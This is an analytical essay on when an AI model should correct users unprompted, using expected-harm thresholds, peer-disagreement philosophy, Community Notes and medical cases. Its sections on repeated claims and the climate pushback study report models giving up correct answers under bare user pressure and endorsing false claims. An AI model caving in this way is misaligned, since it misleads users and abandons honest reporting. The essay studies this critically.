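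Private knowledge has limits, though. People know that they take two medicines, but not necessarily whether the two are safe together. They know that their employer dismissed them on the spot, but may be wrong about whether that was legal. The assistant should usually accept what users say about their own situation and judge the conclusions they draw from it on their merits.

Some users falsely claim expertise. Suppose that half of the people who say they are specialists are genuine and right 98% of the time, and the other half are ordinary users. The assistant from the example above, which is right 95% of the time, would then be right in 61% of its disagreements with them. This is closer to the figure for ordinary users than to the one for specialists, because real specialists rarely disagree with the assistant and so make up only 29% of the self-described specialists who do. The disagreement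 is therefore some evidence against the claimed expertise, and strong evidence if practically every specialist accepts the disputed fact.

Repeating a claim without new reasons doesn't make the user any more likely to be right, at least if people who are right and people who are wrong repeat themselves equally often. People who are wrong may be a little more likely to back down when someone first contradicts them. If so, a user's first refusal to back down is weak evidence that they are right, but a fifth repetition adds no further evidence.

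*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, although the user had given no new reason for either.

### Two views of disagreement between equals

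Philosophers have debated what to do when someone equally well informed and capable disagrees with you. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45.

On the equal-weight view, both parties should now think they are equally likely to be right. Adam Elga's 2007 version of the rule also covers unequal parties. Under it, your confidence that you are right after discovering a disagreement should match the chance you would have given yourself, before working through the question, of being right if such a disagreement arose. The calculation above gives the assistant that chance: 74% against the ordinary user, 28% against the specialist and 50% against a user who is exactly as reliable as the assistant. At 50%, an assistant that considers a wrongful correction even slightly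 worse than a missed one shouldn't make a flat correction. Flagging doubt or running a search would make more sense.

On the steadfast view, a person who has in fact reasoned well from the evidence can stay confident when someone disagrees. Thomas Kelly defended a view of this kind in 2005. If one friend added up the bill correctly, the other's mistake doesn't make the sum wrong. On this view, an assistant that has correctly read the launch date in a reliable source could stay 99% confident whoever objects.

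Part of this is clearly right. If one of the friends says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other shouldn't split the difference. But the equal-weight view can handle this case too, because Elga's rule allows for the circumstances of the disagreement. People who notice that an answer is absurd are nearly always right, however good their friends are at arithmetic. Similarly, an assistant can be nearly certain that a square has four sides because it is hardly ever wrong about such claims.

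Steadfastness is a risky policy for an AI assistant because the assistant will also follow it when it has reasoned badly, and it often can't tell when it has. It tends to be overconfident in its own answers, including the wrong ones. Equal weight relies on a track record that a developer can check, so it seems the safer starting point. The steadfast view is still right that evidence should be able to outweigh a track record. If the assistant searches and finds Tesla's own announcement, it should judge by its accuracy on claims it has checked this way, which is presumably much higher than 95%.

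### Changing an answer for a reason, and caving in

A rational assistant changes its confidence by as much as the new evidence warrants. If it is 95% confident in an answer, it should drop to 74% when it learns that an ordinary user disagrees. It should then sound less sure and perhaps look the matter up, but it shouldn't switch to the user's answer. An assistant caves in when it gives up an answer without enough evidence against it.

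When an assistant makes an unprompted correction, it already knows what the user believes. If it tells someone that the Model S came out in 2012 and they reply "no, it was 2008", it learns almost nothing new unless they also cite a source.

In November 2026 UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London published *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, a large test of whether AI models keep to correct answers when users disagree. The researchers challenged 15 models in three stages on climate answers they had got right. According to Global Issues, the user first disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally presented fabricated evidence. All 15 models gave way. Das reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first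 sign of disagreement.

The "eight in ten" is a share of the answers that changed, not of all answers or of models. If every changed answer counts as one lost, bare disagreement alone accounts for a drop of about 25 to 28 points, which looks like caving in. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the objection was the first sign of the user's opinion, but a stranger's unexplained disagreement is weak evidence against an established fact. A model that changes its answer at the third stage, after seeing what appears to be data, is much easier to excuse.

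Press accounts differ on how far the models went. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that every model eventually confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. According to Global Issues, every model gave way, but only some could be pushed into endorsing such claims. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the report gives no results by model for this experiment, so readers can't tell whether a few very weak models account for much of the drop.

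The test also challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Testing corrections only on false claims has the same flaw in reverse. To tell whether a model is changing its answers for good reason or just giving in, researchers would need to challenge wrong answers as well. If it mostly gives up the wrong ones, rather than giving up right and wrong ones equally readily, it is making some use of the objection.

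Illingworth's own, much smaller test had a milder result. In 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which used three false climate claims and the same kinds of pressure, none of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations. In four of those five, it stopped when the user claimed to be a climate scientist.

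ChatGPT at least gave way to the user's stated credentials, which can be evidence because real expertise should count for a lot. But hardly any climate scientist would make these claims, so ChatGPT should have doubted the credentials instead of dropping the correction. A developer can check whether a model's estimate changed in such a case by asking it about the same claim in a new conversation. If the model again calls the claim false, the user's pressure changed only its answer, not its estimate.

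## Whether contested topics call for a higher threshold

Many people would want an assistant to be slower to correct them about politics or diet than about a car's launch date, because those topics are contested. But a claim can be contested in at least four ways:

- Experts are split. Historians disagree about why so many states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed at the end of the Bronze Age, so a user who puts it all down to drought may or may not be right.
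- Experts agree, but the public doesn't. In June 2026 a rumour spread that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. As DiResta (2026) recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the county's records showed that this was false, but many people went on believing it.
- Expert opinion shifts. In 2000 American paediatricians advised parents to keep peanuts from babies at high risk of allergy until the age of three. They now advise giving peanuts in the first year.
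- The dispute is about values but looks factual. "Nuclear power is too dangerous" sounds like a claim about accidents, but two people who accept the same accident figures can disagree about it, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable.

The threshold doesn't apply to disputes about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, because nobody can check an estimate of how likely the user is to be wrong about them. The assistant can still correct a false accident figure that the user relies on. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar distinction on the social network X, where volunteers who check posts can mark one as an opinion that needs no correction. The other three cases involve claims that are true or false, so the question is whether the assistant should require more confidence before correcting them.

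### Counting the dispute twice

The argument for a higher threshold goes like this:

1. When informed people disagree about a claim, an assistant that thinks the user is wrong about it is more likely to be mistaken than it would be about a settled claim.
2. An assistant that is more likely to be mistaken should require more confidence before it corrects anyone.
3. So the threshold should be higher for contested claims.

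The first premise is plausible, but the second rests on a confusion between the threshold and the probability that the assistant compares with it. The threshold, (W + k) / (M + W), depends only on how much harm each outcome does. A greater chance of being mistaken should lower the assistant's estimate of the probability that the user is wrong, which already makes a correction less likely.

Raising the threshold because a topic is contested can count the dispute twice, since the dispute may already have lowered the assistant's confidence. Suppose an assistant would be 95% sure that a user was wrong if nobody disputed the matter, but is only 80% sure because some specialists side with the user. With the earlier made-up figures of 10 minutes for a missed correction, 30 for a wrongful one and no fixed cost, the threshold is 0.75, so the assistant should still speak. Its expected harm is 6 minutes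 if it corrects the user and 8 if it stays silent. If a developer raises the threshold to 0.9 because the topic is contested, the assistant stays silent and the expected harm is 8 minutes instead of 6.

The ordinary rule already discourages correction when experts really are split. If half of them agree with the user and the assistant has no better information, its estimate that the user is wrong should be near 0.5, well short of the 0.75 threshold.

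This objection assumes that the assistant's probability is calibrated. An assistant can be calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident about disputed claims. Suppose it is "90% sure" that users are wrong about 1,000 claims, and they are wrong about exactly 900. That looks perfect, but the total could break down like this:

| | Claims | User actually wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 900 | 846 | 94% |
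| Contested | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

If the assistant corrected all 1,000 users, nearly half of its corrections on contested claims would be wrongful.

There is some evidence that calibration varies in this way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' overconfidence differed between sets of questions and grew as one kind of task got harder. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields, and its own tests of factual accuracy leave out claims whose truth changes over time. Neither result is specifically about contested claims. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) comes closer with an audit in which an AI auditor asks a model about disputed matters, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation, and looks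 for topics on which the model answers without any hedge more than 33% of the time. This would catch overconfident wording, but an unhedged answer isn't always a mistake, because the evidence on a disputed question can be one-sided.

Recalibrating the assistant so that "90%" on a contested claim counts as 54% would let the threshold stay at 0.75, but this requires known correct answers, which unresolved disputes don't have. A developer could use old disputes that evidence has since settled, but those may have been easier. An assistant will therefore often have only an unchecked probability for a contested claim, which is a good reason for extra caution.

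### Do the errors cost more on contested topics?

A developer could also justify a higher threshold without double counting by showing that wrongful corrections do more harm on contested topics. An assistant that wrongly corrects someone about a car's release year looks careless, but one that wrongly tells a conservative that a claim about an election is false looks biased, and the user may dismiss its later corrections on other subjects too. Professional fact-checkers also have this problem. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, list the public's perception of partisan bias among the limits of fact-checkers' work.

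Accurate corrections can also look partisan. That harm belongs in the fixed cost k, which raises the threshold faster than W does. In Costello and colleagues' first conspiracy-theory experiment, participants found the model that argued against the theory less collaborative than the one that argued for it. This suggests that people mind being contradicted on such topics even when the correction is right.

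Missed corrections may do more harm on contested topics too. A user who believes the Los Angeles rumour may repeat it to friends, stop trusting elections or join in harassing vote counters. One post about the rumour, viewed 4.6 million times, included the words "doors need to be kicked in". Few people would react in these ways to a mistaken belief about the Model S.

How much these changes matter depends on their relative size. In minutes, again with invented figures:

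| | M | W | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 10 | 30 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Wrongful corrections do twice the harm | 10 | 60 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Both errors do twice the harm | 20 | 60 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Both do twice the harm, and any correction annoys | 20 | 60 | 5 | 0.81 |

If wrongful corrections and missed corrections both become more harmful in the same proportion, the threshold hardly moves. It even falls a little, because the fixed burden of making any correction matters less by comparison. Nobody seems to have measured these harms separately for contested topics. A developer who wants a higher threshold for politics would need evidence that the harm from wrongful corrections increases more than the harm from missed ones, and the fact that a topic is contested isn't evidence of that.

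### When the estimates disagree

An assistant that can't check how likely the user is to be wrong may still have several estimates. It might get one from its own reading of the evidence, another from official advice, and a third from how often similar advice has been wrong. One cautious rule is to correct the user only if every credible estimate exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.75 and estimates from 0.70 to 0.95, the assistant holds back. It does so even though most of the range is above the threshold and the midpoint is 0.825. The price of this caution, with M = 10, W = 30 and k = 0, depends on which estimate is right:

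| Probability that the user is wrong | Harm of silence | Harm of correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.825 | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

By staying silent, the assistant avoids a possible loss of 2 minutes but gives up a possible gain of 8. The rule also doesn't minimise the worst case, because the highest expected harm is 9.5 minutes for silence and 9 for correcting.

A higher threshold for contested topics makes sense only if silence is the default unless there is a clear case against it. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a decision rule of this form in 1986, in which a person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability they take seriously. This has some appeal for unrequested corrections, since the user didn't ask for the assistant's opinion. It has much less appeal when the user wants the assistant to write the disputed claim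 into a report, because the assistant would then be changing the status quo even if it didn't comment on the claim.

An assistant that holds back from a flat correction can still flag its doubt. With the earlier figures, a doubt flag was better than silence whenever the probability was above about 0.39, and the estimates, which range from 0.70 to 0.95, are all above that. A flat correction was better than the flag only above about 0.89, and some of the estimates are lower. The assistant should therefore say that the claim is in dispute and worth checking.

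The rule is for untested estimates. If a developer has checked a model's calibration on the kind of claim in question, the single tested probability is better, and requiring every other estimate to agree would again count the dispute twice.

### Buying silence

If one low estimate is enough to stop the assistant from correcting a user, anyone who can produce such an estimate can prevent the correction. A company could pay for a few contrary reports about its product, and a political party could have its supporters deny a vote count. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research that made the link between smoking and cancer look more doubtful than it was.

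Arguably, only informed disagreement should widen the range of estimates. In the Los Angeles case, the Associated Press results feed first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the mayor, Karen Bass, and added the votes for Pratt's group a minute later. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Across both, Pratt received 21,870 votes and Bass received 12,850. A federal prosecutor from Donald Trump's own Justice Department reviewed the county's records and called the rumour false.

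Anyone who knows all this has no reason to put the probability that the rumour is false as low as 0.70. Millions of people saw posts about it, but the posts that repeated the screenshot added no further evidence. Denials from people who would have made them whatever the county published added none either. A person's opinion is evidence about a claim only if they would have been less likely to hold it had the facts been different.

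This answer works well for vote counts but less well for paid research, which can look as informed as any other. The assistant would have to judge the studies themselves, and it might dismiss a minority that turns out to be right. That risk seems worth taking when the evidence is as plain as a public record, but the assistant should be slower to dismiss dissenters when the evidence is less clear.

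### Correcting a claim about what experts think

An assistant that can't tell whether a claim is true may still know what specialists think of it. Suppose a user writes that drought alone brought down the Bronze Age states and that historians agree about this. The assistant might be only 60% sure that the first part is wrong but 97% sure that the second is. It can say that historians still disagree about the causes, without correcting the drought theory itself.

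The assistant can also report expert opinion to a user who hasn't mentioned the experts. If it says "Most specialists now think otherwise," it is making a claim it can be confident about, and the user can decide how far to trust the specialists. The remark still implies that the user is wrong, so it carries some of the risks of an ordinary correction, and it can do harm if the specialists are mistaken.

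An assistant also has to know what specialists think and how sure they are. Climate science offers a good test because the UN's climate panel attaches a confidence level to many of its findings. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) uses 8,094 such statements to compare models' confidence with that of the scientists. More reasoning didn't make models better at judging how confident the scientists were. Expert opinion can also change after a model's training data ends, so a claim about what specialists "now" think is worth checking with a search.

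When the facts are settled, an assistant should state them instead of reporting opinion. "Most election officials reject this" makes the Los Angeles count sound like a matter of opinion. "The county's records show 21,870 votes for Pratt" is more informative and harder to dismiss.

### Peanuts before and after 2015

Imagine an assistant in 2005 with the medical knowledge of the time. A mother asks it for a week of meals for her six-month-old, who has severe eczema. She mentions that she is stirring peanut butter into the porridge because eating peanuts early helps prevent peanut allergy.

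The official advice at the time was against her. *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) notes that British guidelines in 1998 and American ones in 2000 recommended keeping allergenic foods from high-risk infants. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advised delaying dairy products until age one, eggs until two, and peanuts, nuts and fish until three. Someone confident enough to correct the mother would have told her, as many paediatricians would have, that she had it backwards, that eczema put her baby at high risk, and that she should stop the peanut butter until the child was three.

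It would have been a wrongful correction. Du Toit and colleagues had noticed that Jewish children in Britain were ten times as likely to have a peanut allergy as Israeli children of similar ancestry. Israeli parents usually introduced peanut-based foods at about seven months, while British parents typically gave none in the first year. To test whether this mattered, the team ran the LEAP trial (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), which enrolled 640 British infants between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. The team randomly assigned them to avoid peanuts or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week until they turned five, then tested nearly all of them for the allergy by giving them peanut under supervision.

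| Result of a skin test at the start | Infants analysed | Allergic at five, avoided peanuts | Allergic at five, ate peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% |

According to the combined figures in *Prevention of Food Allergy*, if 100 mothers of such babies had followed the corrector's advice instead of feeding their babies peanuts regularly, about 14 more children would have become allergic.

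The mother wasn't entirely right, though. The trial left out 76 infants with stronger skin reactions, according to *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*. Seven of the roughly 320 infants assigned to eat peanuts reacted to the supervised first dose, and the researchers told those infants' parents to avoid peanuts. American guidelines from 2017 recommend peanuts from four to six months for babies with severe eczema, but only after a specialist has evaluated the baby, as Science-Based Medicine's *Peanut allergy prevention advice does a 180* explains. A well-informed assistant would not have corrected the mother's belief about prevention, but would have told her to have the baby tested before giving it peanuts.

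An assistant in 2005 couldn't have known the result of the trial, which began enrolling infants in December 2006, but it could have noticed how little evidence supported the official advice. Science-Based Medicine quotes the AAP's caveat from 2000 that "conclusive studies are not yet available". A later Canadian position statement, *Dietary exposures and allergy prevention in high-risk infants*, describes the advice as expert opinion without convincing data behind it.

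An assistant that trusted the guideline might have been 90% sure that the mother was wrong, while one that looked at the evidence behind it might have been only 50% sure. (These figures are guesses, since nobody recorded such estimates.) Under the all-estimates rule, an assistant with both estimates would not have corrected her. A well-calibrated assistant wouldn't have needed that rule, because a fair reading of the evidence would probably have left it less than 75% sure.

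A higher threshold for contested topics might not have helped, because British and American guidelines on infant feeding gave similar advice. A developer who listed contested topics in 2005 might well have left the subject out. The weak evidence for that advice was a better warning sign.

Reporting expert opinion would not have been enough either. In 2005 the assistant could truthfully have said that paediatricians advised waiting until age three, but a worried mother would probably still have thrown out the peanut butter. The assistant would have had to add that the paediatricians themselves said they had no conclusive studies.

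The best response changed as the evidence did:

| Year | State of the evidence and advice | Parent who gives peanuts early | Parent who waits until three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Official advice to wait, based on expert opinion | Mention the advice and how weak its basis is | Nothing to correct with confidence |
| 2010 | Advice to wait withdrawn in 2008 for lack of evidence | Nothing to correct with confidence | Say that doctors have withdrawn the advice |
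| Since 2017 | Official advice to start early, based on a randomised trial | Mention testing if the baby is at high risk | Correct |

An assistant should correct a parent who, in 2026, delays introducing peanut because "the experts keep changing their minds." Experts have recommended both delaying peanut and introducing it early, but only early introduction is supported by a large trial. The American Academy of Pediatrics reports that peanut allergies among children up to three fell by 27.2% after the new guidance. That study compared children from different periods, so other changes may have contributed, but the trial doesn't have this weakness.

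Contemporary Pediatrics' *Early introduction of the “Big Eight” allergenic foods* argues that experts had so little evidence in 2000 that they would have done better to give no advice. It seems an assistant would also do better not to volunteer a correction that rests only on such advice. This doesn't mean that expert agreement is generally worth little. Science-Based Medicine cites researchers who identified 146 medical practices that later studies contradicted, but researchers may be more likely to test practices that are already in doubt, so we can't infer from this how often standard advice is wrong.

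### Community Notes

X already publishes unrequested corrections under a rule much like the all-estimates one. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. AI systems now write many of the notes too. According to a headline in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write 50% of them.

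X used a majority vote at first and switched to the present rule in March 2022, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. The new rule scores a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings with this formula, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti set out:

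predicted rating = β₀ + βₙ + βᵣ + θₙ × θᵣ

Here β₀ is a baseline for all ratings, βᵣ is how generous the rater is, and θₙ and θᵣ are the positions of the note and the rater on a scale of viewpoints. X infers these positions from who rates which notes as helpful, without asking anyone about their politics. In the United States, they largely match left and right. The remaining term, βₙ, is the note's appeal to raters regardless of their viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

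Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (βᵣ = 0), and 80 raters have position +1 while 20 have position −1. If everyone finds a note helpful, the best fit is θₙ = 0 and βₙ = 0.7. If only the 80 find it helpful, the best fit is θₙ = 0.5 and βₙ = 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for one side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the other. A majority vote would show both notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) gives the real cut-off for βₙ as 0.4, so X would show only the first. The real system also shrinks its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores. Because βₙ measures a note's appeal across viewpoints and not the probability that it is true, the 0.4 cut-off can't be compared with a probability threshold such as 0.75.

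The notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least in medicine. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. The notes also appear to have wide trust across the political spectrum, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*. So the rule may well reduce the harm that corrections do when they look partisan.

But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X showed only 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading up to March 2025. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful and never reached a verdict on the remaining 85.22%. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, using data up to June 2026, put the share shown at about 10% and falling. Some notes should not be shown, and several may concern the same post, so these figures don't mean that X misses nine errors in ten.

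Agreement also takes time. In early 2025, half of the notes X showed appeared within 15 hours and 17 minutes of the original post. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, who looked at a longer period, found an average of 65.7 hours, presumably because some notes came very late. Many people will have read a post by then. Even a note that passes may not stay up. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that later ratings can remove it.

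Omissions are worst on the topics that most divide the public. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes passed, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same weeks. The share was 39% for notes about scams and impersonation, which are less politically divisive. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked at posts with false claims about the 2026 midterm elections and found that only 13 had notes and the other 93.1% had none.

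The Los Angeles rumour was one of the clearest failures. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated it, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, and X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked. DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can work as a veto on a basic fact-check. This can happen without anyone organising it, although a fairly small group might be able to organise one. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings and is more politically polarised than the rest.

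The same rule also blocked the eight notes that defended the rumour, but a rule that counts only informed disagreement would have blocked those and still let the accurate ones through. An assistant should therefore not copy X's rule for claims that public records can settle. If a user mentions in passing that Pratt got none of the 24,000 votes, the assistant should correct them, however many people believe the claim.

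The assistant can still look for evidence that both sides might accept. The office of California's Democratic governor called the rumour a lie, and the Trump administration's prosecutor called it false. A conservative user is more likely to believe the prosecutor, so the assistant should cite the prosecutor along with the county's figures.

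## Whether higher stakes for the user raise or lower the threshold

Correcting someone about their medicine seems to call for more confidence than correcting them about the Model S, because a wrongful correction could injure them. But silence about a real mistake could injure them too. The threshold depends on how the two harms compare, which is easier to see if we split the formula in two:

(W + k) / (M + W) = W / (M + W) + k / (M + W)

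If both harms become 100 times as large, the first term doesn't change and the second shrinks to a hundredth of its size. With k = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 when M = W = 1 and about 0.50 when M = W = 100. So when both harms grow by the same factor, the assistant needs less confidence, as it did for contested topics, and in trivial matters it needs more.

The fixed cost k may also grow with the stakes, since hearing that your medicine is dangerous is frightening even when it's true. If k grows in the same proportion as M and W, the threshold does not change. Higher stakes raise the threshold only if k or W grows faster than M.

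Higher stakes make it more important to estimate the probability accurately. When the true probability is 0.05 from the threshold and the estimate falls on the other side, the expected loss is 2 minutes with the earlier figures and 20 minutes when both harms are ten times as large. Checking becomes more worthwhile for the same reason. A half-minute search that always finds the right answer was worth running when q was between about 0.06 and 0.98, and is now worth running when q is between about 0.005 and 0.998. A developer who wants an assistant to be careful about medicine should therefore make it look things up more often before changing the threshold.

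### Two users and their tablets

Suppose a user with flu asks an assistant to rearrange her meetings and mentions that she takes two 500 mg paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets four times a day, with a cold-and-flu drink in between. She says this is safe because they are different medicines. The tablets alone reach the usual adult limit of 4 grams a day. Many cold-and-flu drinks also contain paracetamol, but some don't, and the assistant doesn't know which kind she has. If hers does and nobody tells her, she may damage her liver, whereas a needless warning would lead her to read the packet and perhaps go without the drink for an evening.

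Another user asks for the same help and mentions that he has to keep taking his epilepsy tablets, although his last seizure was three years ago. Some people can stop taking these drugs after a few years without seizures, so the assistant suspects that he no longer needs them. If it is right but stays silent, he takes unnecessary tablets until his next check-up. If it is wrong and persuades him to stop, he may have a seizure, possibly while driving.

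Here are some invented figures, in minutes:

| | Cold-and-flu drink | Epilepsy tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Missed correction (M) | 600 | 15 |
| Wrongful correction (W) | 15 | 600 |
| Any correction (k) | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold | 16/615 = 0.03 | 601/615 = 0.98 |

The 600 minutes is an average over all possible outcomes. Most people who go a little over the limit for a day come to no harm, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 hours of healthy life is an average loss of 600 minutes.

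M and W add up to 615 in both cases, so by that measure the stakes are equal, yet one threshold is close to 0 and the other is close to 1. A developer who required 90% confidence for all medical corrections would get both cases wrong. At 60% confidence about the drink, the assistant would stay silent, with an expected harm of 360 minutes instead of 7 if it spoke. At 92% confidence about the epilepsy tablets, it would speak, with an expected harm of 49 minutes instead of about 14 if it stayed silent.

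Sometimes both errors are dangerous. Too much insulin can make a person with diabetes pass out from low blood sugar, and too little can make them seriously ill from high blood sugar. If M and W are both 600, the threshold is about 0.5, although the stakes are higher than in either of the other cases. Looking things up or asking the user for details is most useful here.

A threshold of 0.03 doesn't justify telling the first user flatly that she is taking too much, because that is probably false. The assistant can instead give a warning that is true whatever the drink contains: "Check whether the drink contains paracetamol. If it does, don't take the drink as well, because your tablets already bring you to the daily limit."

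Wording matters even more for the second user. Suppose the assistant suggests asking a doctor whether he still needs the tablets, which takes half a minute and resolves 60% of real mistakes. If one in ten people who need their tablets stops taking them after reading this, the assistant should be 88% confident that the user is mistaken before suggesting it. If adding "don't stop without medical advice" cuts that to one in 100, the assistant needs to be only 43% confident.

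### Undoing, checking and waiting

If someone can undo an error later, the only harm is the effort of undoing it and whatever happens in the meantime. This applies to M and W separately. The second user can restart his tablets when he learns that the assistant was wrong, but he can't undo a seizure. The first user can't undo liver damage, but she loses almost nothing by putting off the drink until she has read the packet.

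The assistant can usually speak at a lower confidence if the user can check before acting. Suppose nine in ten people in the second user's position would call a pharmacist before changing anything, and the pharmacist would correct the mistake. W then falls from 600 to about 60, and the threshold from 0.98 to 0.81. Easy checking doesn't reduce M in the same way, because a person who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to check. M falls only if the person would check anyway, as an editor would when going through every date in a manuscript.

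Waiting to correct the user, as with the date in the literature review, works only if the assistant can speak again before the harm is done. Often it can't count on that, because the user may close the window and act. A user who asks for help wording an angry email is about to do something irreversible, so the assistant should raise any doubt about the facts before the user sends it.

### The scaffolding, the stove and the smoke

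OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes examples of when the assistant should speak and when it should wait. In each, the user is streaming video to the assistant and hasn't asked about any danger.

- The user is working under scaffolding that looks very unstable. The assistant should point this out.
- The user leaves a pan on a lit stove and steps out of view. The assistant should say nothing, and the document marks "Don't leave a pan unattended" as a premature warning.
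- Some time later, black smoke rises from the pan. The assistant should now speak, and silence would be a violation.

These users haven't stated a belief, but they are acting as if the scaffolding will hold and the pan is safe. In unclear cases, OpenAI tells the assistant to wait for "sufficient signal that danger is imminent". The single required probability that this wording seems to imply doesn't explain the stove case very well.

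Suppose there is a 2% chance that the unattended pan will start a fire. A fire costs 1,000 minutes, a needless warning 4, and hearing any warning 1. The threshold is 5/1,004, or about 0.5%, so by the simple rule the assistant should speak as soon as the user walks away. But the simple rule compares speaking now with never speaking. If smoke gives enough warning in nine fires out of ten, the assistant can also wait for it:

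| Policy | Expected harm in minutes |
|---|---|
| Never speak | 20.0 |
| Speak at once | 4.9 |
| Wait, and speak if there is smoke | 2.0 |

So the assistant is right to stay silent about the pan, because a much better signal will probably arrive in time. If smoke gave enough warning in only half of fires, waiting would lose 10 minutes and the assistant should speak at once. Scaffolding can collapse without any further sign, and looking up takes a second, so the assistant has little reason to wait.

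These are easy cases. The document describes the scaffolding as "likely to fall", so the probability and the possible harm are both high. A better test would be scaffolding that looks slightly loose, with perhaps a 5% chance of falling. An assistant that compared harms would favour a warning, while one that took "sufficient signal" to mean "probably" would stay silent. But with a low threshold on a camera that runs all day, a user who hears 20 needless warnings in a morning may ignore the next one.

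In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version organised around five values, including minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and the same is true of the scaffolding.

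This kind of timing is hard for models. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. The models had to decide when to warn using only past and current frames. In one video, an infant starts to climb the rail of a crib about eight seconds before falling. In another, a car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before a cyclist is hit.

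Under the strictest score, a model's first warning counted only if it came after the danger became visible, came at least a second before the accident, and named the right danger. No model met this standard in more than 20% of the accident videos. Models that detected more accidents also gave more false alarms, and making a model more sensitive mostly turned missed warnings into premature ones. When the start of a danger was ambiguous, the annotators chose a later moment, so some of the warnings counted as premature may have been reasonable.

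The models did better in homes, where dangers tend to look unusual, than on the road, where ordinary traffic looks much like the moments before a crash. Lowering the threshold is of limited help to drivers if the assistant can't tell the two apart. The scoring also counts every accident equally, so it can't show whether models warn users sooner when the possible injury is worse.

### Do models respond to the stakes?

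Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) suggest an answer in the title of their study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each presupposing that a politician did something at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke to the Christian Democrats. The questions varied in their grammar, the parties involved and how likely the activity was. Each model answered every question three times, and seven people classified the answers.

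| Model | Rejected the false claim | Went along with it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

(The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but its detailed results give 16%, and only that figure makes the three categories add up.)

"High stakes" here means that the subject is politics, where false claims can mislead voters. Sieker and colleagues had no low-stakes questions for comparison, so their results don't show that high stakes make models worse. *Cancer-Myth* has the same limitation because all its questions are about cancer. The German questions also had no versions with true claims, so they can't be used to measure how often models make wrongful corrections. The models are now old, and two were small even for their time, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

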